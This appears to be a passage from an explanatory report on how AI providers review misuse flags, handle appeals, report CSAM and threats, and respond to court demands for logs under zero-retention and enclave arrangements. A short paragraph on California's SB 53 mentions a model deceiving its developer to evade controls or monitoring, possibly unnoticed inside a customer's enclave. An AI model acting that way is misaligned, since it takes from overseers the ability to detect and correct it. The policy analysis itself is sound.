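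Misuse spread over many requests is harder to find when it goes through companies that build products on Claude. Cognition, which sells AI agents for programming, welcomed EFS because "customer data and identities never leave our side". Anthropic may then see thousands of Cognition's users as one customer, and can't tell whether any of them also has an account with a competing product.

Monitoring is also split between cloud platforms. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards for EFS and keeps the data in its own environment. If the criminal used the bank's key on Bedrock and the hospital's on Google Cloud, Amazon and Google would each be monitoring part of the attack, and neither could read what the other's customer had stored.

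## Who reviews flags, hears appeals and reports crimes?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and Private Safety Processing (PSP) both let customers investigate flags on their own text. That can be a lot of work, because most flags are false alarms even when the classifier is very accurate. Suppose that a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of flags that are right is

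95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

If each flag came from a different account and the provider suspended them all, it would cut off about 105 innocent accounts for every guilty one.

### Checking again, or waiting for more flags

A second classifier can recheck the flagged requests. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. Real classifiers aren't independent, because they tend to flag the same harmless requests, such as a chemistry lesson that resembles a dangerous one. If the second classifier repeated a fifth of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain, and only about 4% of the remaining flags would be right.

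A provider can also wait until an account has several flags before suspecting it. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and five of those accounts sent all the harmful requests, 20 each. With a threshold of four flags, the provider would almost certainly catch all five. An innocent account would have about a 1 in 275,000 chance of reaching four flags, so the provider would wrongly suspect fewer than one account on average.

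This works only if abusers keep using the same accounts. If 100 people sent one harmful request each, none of them would reach the threshold. The calculation also holds only if false flags are spread randomly across accounts. If 100 of the accounts belonged to toxicologists and security testers, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of their requests, about 74 of them would reach four flags, compared with five real abusers. Someone would still have to tell the two groups apart, although checking 79 accounts is far easier than checking 10,000 flags.

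### Who can read a flagged request

Reading all 10,000 flags at three minutes each would take about 500 hours. The provider's own staff would probably be the best reviewers in one respect, because they may recognize an attack they have already seen at another customer. Anthropic used such reviewers under its 30-day rule and logged every conversation they opened. A log discourages snooping as long as someone independent of the reviewers checks it.

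Anthropic still thinks human review is useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Many of its customers wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared to handle regulated material. An employee can also find out things the provider can't, such as whether a colleague who asked how to break into a server had been hired to test it.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst CBINEWS interviewed in August, before Anthropic announced EFS, described the disagreement as one over who investigates. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case to the customer. He added that zero data retention (ZDR) moves forensic work without removing it. A large bank has a security team that can do this work. The paralegal's firm may have one IT manager, who would have to judge whether a question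 about solvents is a step toward a nerve agent.

An outside body would have less of a stake in the outcome than either company. It would need experts in several fields, an agreement with each customer and its own secure storage. That storage would be another place where hackers or courts could seek the text. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets users of online platforms take moderation disputes to certified outside bodies, but those disputes usually concern posts that other people have seen.

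Another model could review flags inside an enclave within seconds, without showing the text to anyone. But the model judges in the Microsoft tests described earlier were weakest on harmless prompts, which account for over 99% of the flags in the example above.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who newly sees the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff, through a logged path | Know attacks on other customers | Customers may be forbidden to show them the text | Provider |
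| Customer's staff | Know what the user was supposed to be doing | May lack expertise, or be the abusers | Nobody outside the customer |
| Outside body | Has little stake in the outcome | Slow and costly to set up | The outside body |
| Another model in an enclave | Fast and private | Often repeats the classifier's mistakes | Nobody, unless the enclave fails |

### When the customer is the suspect

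Review by the customer fails if the customer is the abuser. Under PSP, the customer receives the full alert, so a criminal company would learn which of its activities were flagged and could change its methods. At an honest company, a dishonest security manager could mark the flags on their own requests as false alarms.

A similar problem exists with private GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that a business can restrict to its own staff. ConductAtlas recorded a clause in an OpenAI document dated October 14, 2026, under which the customer must initiate any moderation of these GPTs, for example after a colleague reports one, so abuse will go unreported if everyone with access takes part in it.

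A company can protect itself against one dishonest reviewer by sending alerts to two departments, such as security and legal. If the company itself is dishonest, the provider has to rely on what it can see. Under PSP, OpenAI can see the category and severity of each alert, along with ordinary account records. According to the policy for its newest models, Anthropic keeps enforcing its rules against customers who temporarily have ZDR on those models.

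Suppose a provider receives the flag "cyberattack, high" three times in a week from the same customer. The customer might be a criminal front, a security firm doing its job, or a hospital whose access key someone has stolen. The provider can check whether the customer declared security testing when it signed up, and whether its requests have started coming from a new country. If these checks don't explain the flags, the fairest response is one the provider can reverse. It could replace the access key, ask for an explanation, or switch off help with hacking while leaving the rest of the model available.

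OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists penalties from warnings to the loss of an account, and factors the company considers, including severity and past violations. A permanent ban based only on a flag's category and severity would be hard to justify unless the provider knew that such flags were nearly always right. Test prompts and successful appeals could give it a rough idea of how often they are.

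For the most dangerous categories, a provider may reasonably suspend an account immediately and review the case afterwards. If one in 20 severe flags is correct, suspending every flagged account for three days means that 19 innocent customers lose a combined 57 days of service for each abuser stopped. That might be acceptable when the suspected abuse is help with a biological weapon, but not when it is spam.

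### Clearing your name without showing the text

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeals amounted to about 3.6% of the bans, and about 3.3% of them succeeded. Many people banned for using Claude from unsupported countries would have had no grounds for an appeal. But some innocent users probably gave up or opened another account, so the small number of appeals doesn't show that the other bans were correct.

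A provider that keeps text can reread it when someone appeals. Under PSP, OpenAI's staff can reread it only if the customer chooses to share it. Suppose the classifier flagged the paralegal's firm because a client's supply contract listed ingredients for chemical weapons. To clear itself, the firm might have to show OpenAI the contract, and it would probably need the client's permission. If the client refused, an innocent firm could lose its account. Because most flags are false, most people who face this choice will have done nothing wrong.

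A dishonest customer could also appeal with a harmless document instead of the flagged one. Message franking tags could prevent this. When the classifier flagged a text, the software would send the provider only a tag and give the customer the key, so that the provider could later check that an appeal contained the same text. If the software tagged each paragraph with its own key, the customer could reveal only the paragraphs about chemicals and keep the names and prices secret. The provider would know those paragraphs were genuine but might still need the others to understand them.

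The firm could instead ask a larger model in an enclave to reread the whole exchange and tell the provider only whether the flag was right. If the model repeated the mistake, the firm would again have to show the text to a person, preferably an outside expert with a duty of confidentiality rather than the provider's staff. A provider shouldn't treat a refusal to share text as a sign of guilt, because lawyers and doctors often have a duty to refuse.

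To appeal effectively, a customer also needs a reason for the decision and a quick answer. OpenAI's moderation policy says only that OpenAI "may" notify users with details and reasons, and a customer who gets no reason won't know which text to look at. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing appeals, with more time for complex reports. Losing access for two weeks would annoy an individual chatbot user but could ruin a company whose product depends on the model. Allowing limited access during the appeal would reduce the damage.

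### Child abuse material

American law treats child sexual abuse material (CSAM) differently from most other misuse by requiring providers to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to the police. The duty begins when a provider obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offense, according to the current law as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The limits for smaller providers are $600,000 and $850,000.

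Under a privacy clause in the U.S. Code (2022), providers don't have to monitor their users or scan what they send. There is a constitutional reason to keep scanning voluntary, because courts could treat a legally required scan as a government search, which generally needs a warrant.

A provider that uses homomorphic encryption (HE) and receives no verdict therefore has nothing to report, and it doesn't break this law by failing to look. If an enclave sends the provider the verdict "CSAM, severe" without the image, the provider knows that a classifier flagged something, but not whether the classifier was right. The words "actual knowledge" don't settle whether that is enough to require a report.

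OpenAI avoids this uncertainty for images because its exception to ZDR lets a person check flagged images before the company reports them. The exception doesn't cover text. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, a completed report also counts as a request to preserve the material for one year. OpenAI could therefore hardly promise to delete everything immediately.

Investigators need more than a verdict. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that reports include the file itself, the prompt, the account's identifiers, the time of each event and whether the image appears to be AI-generated. For suspected enticement or trafficking, it recommends including enough of the conversation to show what the messages meant. A provider that had only a verdict could report the account and the time but little else.

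OpenAI also recommends that a person review AI-generated flags before the company reports them, because low-confidence automated reports waste investigators' time. Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police needed one to open files that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have ruled the other way. difflabai's proposed enclave would send encrypted reports to the authorities without anyone at the provider reading them, so police could need a warrant to open them.

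The number of cases is small enough for human review. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, or about 27 a day. An enclave could release only images that match known CSAM, because such matches are rarely wrong. New and AI-generated images aren't in any database of known CSAM, so the enclave would need a classifier to detect them and would sometimes send a reviewer an innocent family photo. A better classifier would make these errors less common. OpenAI released a new detection tool in November 2026 and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

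Blocked prompts may become more important as evidence. According to a count that OpenAI cites, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. OpenAI wants states to make clear that trying to generate such material is also a crime, even if the model refuses. If they do, an enclave that silently blocked a request and kept no record would destroy evidence of a crime.

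### Threats and other crimes

American law generally doesn't require a provider to report other crimes, so companies set their own rules. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI tells the police about some threats of serious physical harm to others. It doesn't report cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), compared conversations with AI to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Doctors and lawyers can also break confidentiality in some cases to prevent serious harm.

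A provider that sees only the flag "violence, high" can't tell whether the user has threatened someone, plans to harm themselves or is writing a crime novel. More precise categories would help, but the police would still need the text of the prompt. The provider could alert the customer, whose staff can read the text and call the police. This wouldn't work if the person making the threat also received the alert.

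### Incidents the provider can't see

Newer laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The deadlines in both laws depend on the developer finding out about the incident, so neither law appears to require developers to read prompts.

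Most flags also fall well short of these laws' definitions. SB 53 covers events such as deaths or injuries after a model escapes its developer's control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, so a blocked request for a nerve agent wouldn't count. If someone used a private AI service to cause a disaster, the provider would probably learn of the disaster from the news, but if it couldn't read the text, it might never learn that its model was involved.

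SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception might cause no visible harm at first, so no victim or news report would alert the developer. If it happened inside a customer's enclave and the classifier there missed it, the developer would not know to report it.

The EU's AI Act seems to require more. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay. A provider can hardly track incidents if it has cut itself off from all information about them. It could meet at least part of this duty without reading prompts, by collecting verdicts from enclaves, giving victims a way to complain and requiring customers by contract to report what they find. The contractual requirement would matter most under EFS and PSP, where the customer holds the evidence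 but these duties fall on the model's developer.

### What a court can demand

Text that a provider keeps can become evidence in a lawsuit unrelated to misuse. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI models, and other publishers joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to show how it used their work.

On May 13, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In January, Wang had refused a broader request and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted, but OpenAI never committed to doing so. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, reasoning that some users might want to delete chats because they were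 using ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). By then, logs that OpenAI normally deleted within 30 days had accumulated for more than four months. In October, the company was still storing some user data from April to September, and only a small legal and security team could open it.

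The order didn't affect API customers with ZDR. OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers, so no judge could have recovered their past prompts from it. OpenAI did store ChatGPT Enterprise chats. The court chose to exclude them from the order, but another judge might have included them.

The publishers also wanted OpenAI to hand over chats. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' works. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein agreed on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains the decision:

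- OpenAI held tens of billions of chats, so the sample was a small part of the total. The removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users further protection.
- Chats unrelated to the news could still matter, because they might support OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair.
- OpenAI had compared the chats to secretly recorded phone calls. Stein rejected the comparison because users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily.
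- The court didn't have to choose the least burdensome way of producing the evidence.

The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against copying protected works (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). This brought the total ordered to more than five times the original sample.

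Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cares about privacy shouldn't keep data longer than it needs to. But a company can't safely start deleting evidence once someone has sued. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding its ability to search them. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

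During the dispute, OpenAI said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even the company couldn't read them. It also said that its automated systems might still pass critical cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. A court could again demand any readable copies made for those reviewers. The Next Web notes that PSP doesn't cover consumer plans, so it doesn't help ordinary ChatGPT users.

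The 2025 order applied to logs that OpenAI was already creating and then deleting. It didn't require the company to start recording text it had never stored. If a court or government ordered that, a provider with ordinary ZDR could comply by changing its software. If the provider used an enclave, the change would appear in a public log of code versions.

| Arrangement | What a court could get from the provider | What it could get from the customer |
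|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-day logs | Recent text, and future text if it orders the provider to stop deleting | Any copies the customer kept |
| ZDR | Account records and any stored verdicts | Any copies the customer kept |
| PSP or EFS with customer storage | Account records and whatever signals the provider keeps | Stored prompts and answers |
| Enclave that releases verdicts | Account records and verdicts | Any copies the customer kept |
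| HE without a verdict | Account records and any stored ciphertext | Any copies the customer kept, and possibly the key |

When the customer stores the text, a court that wants it has to ask the customer. If someone demanded the paralegal's prompts, her firm could claim privilege before any outsider read them. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, had to rely mainly on OpenAI to object for them.
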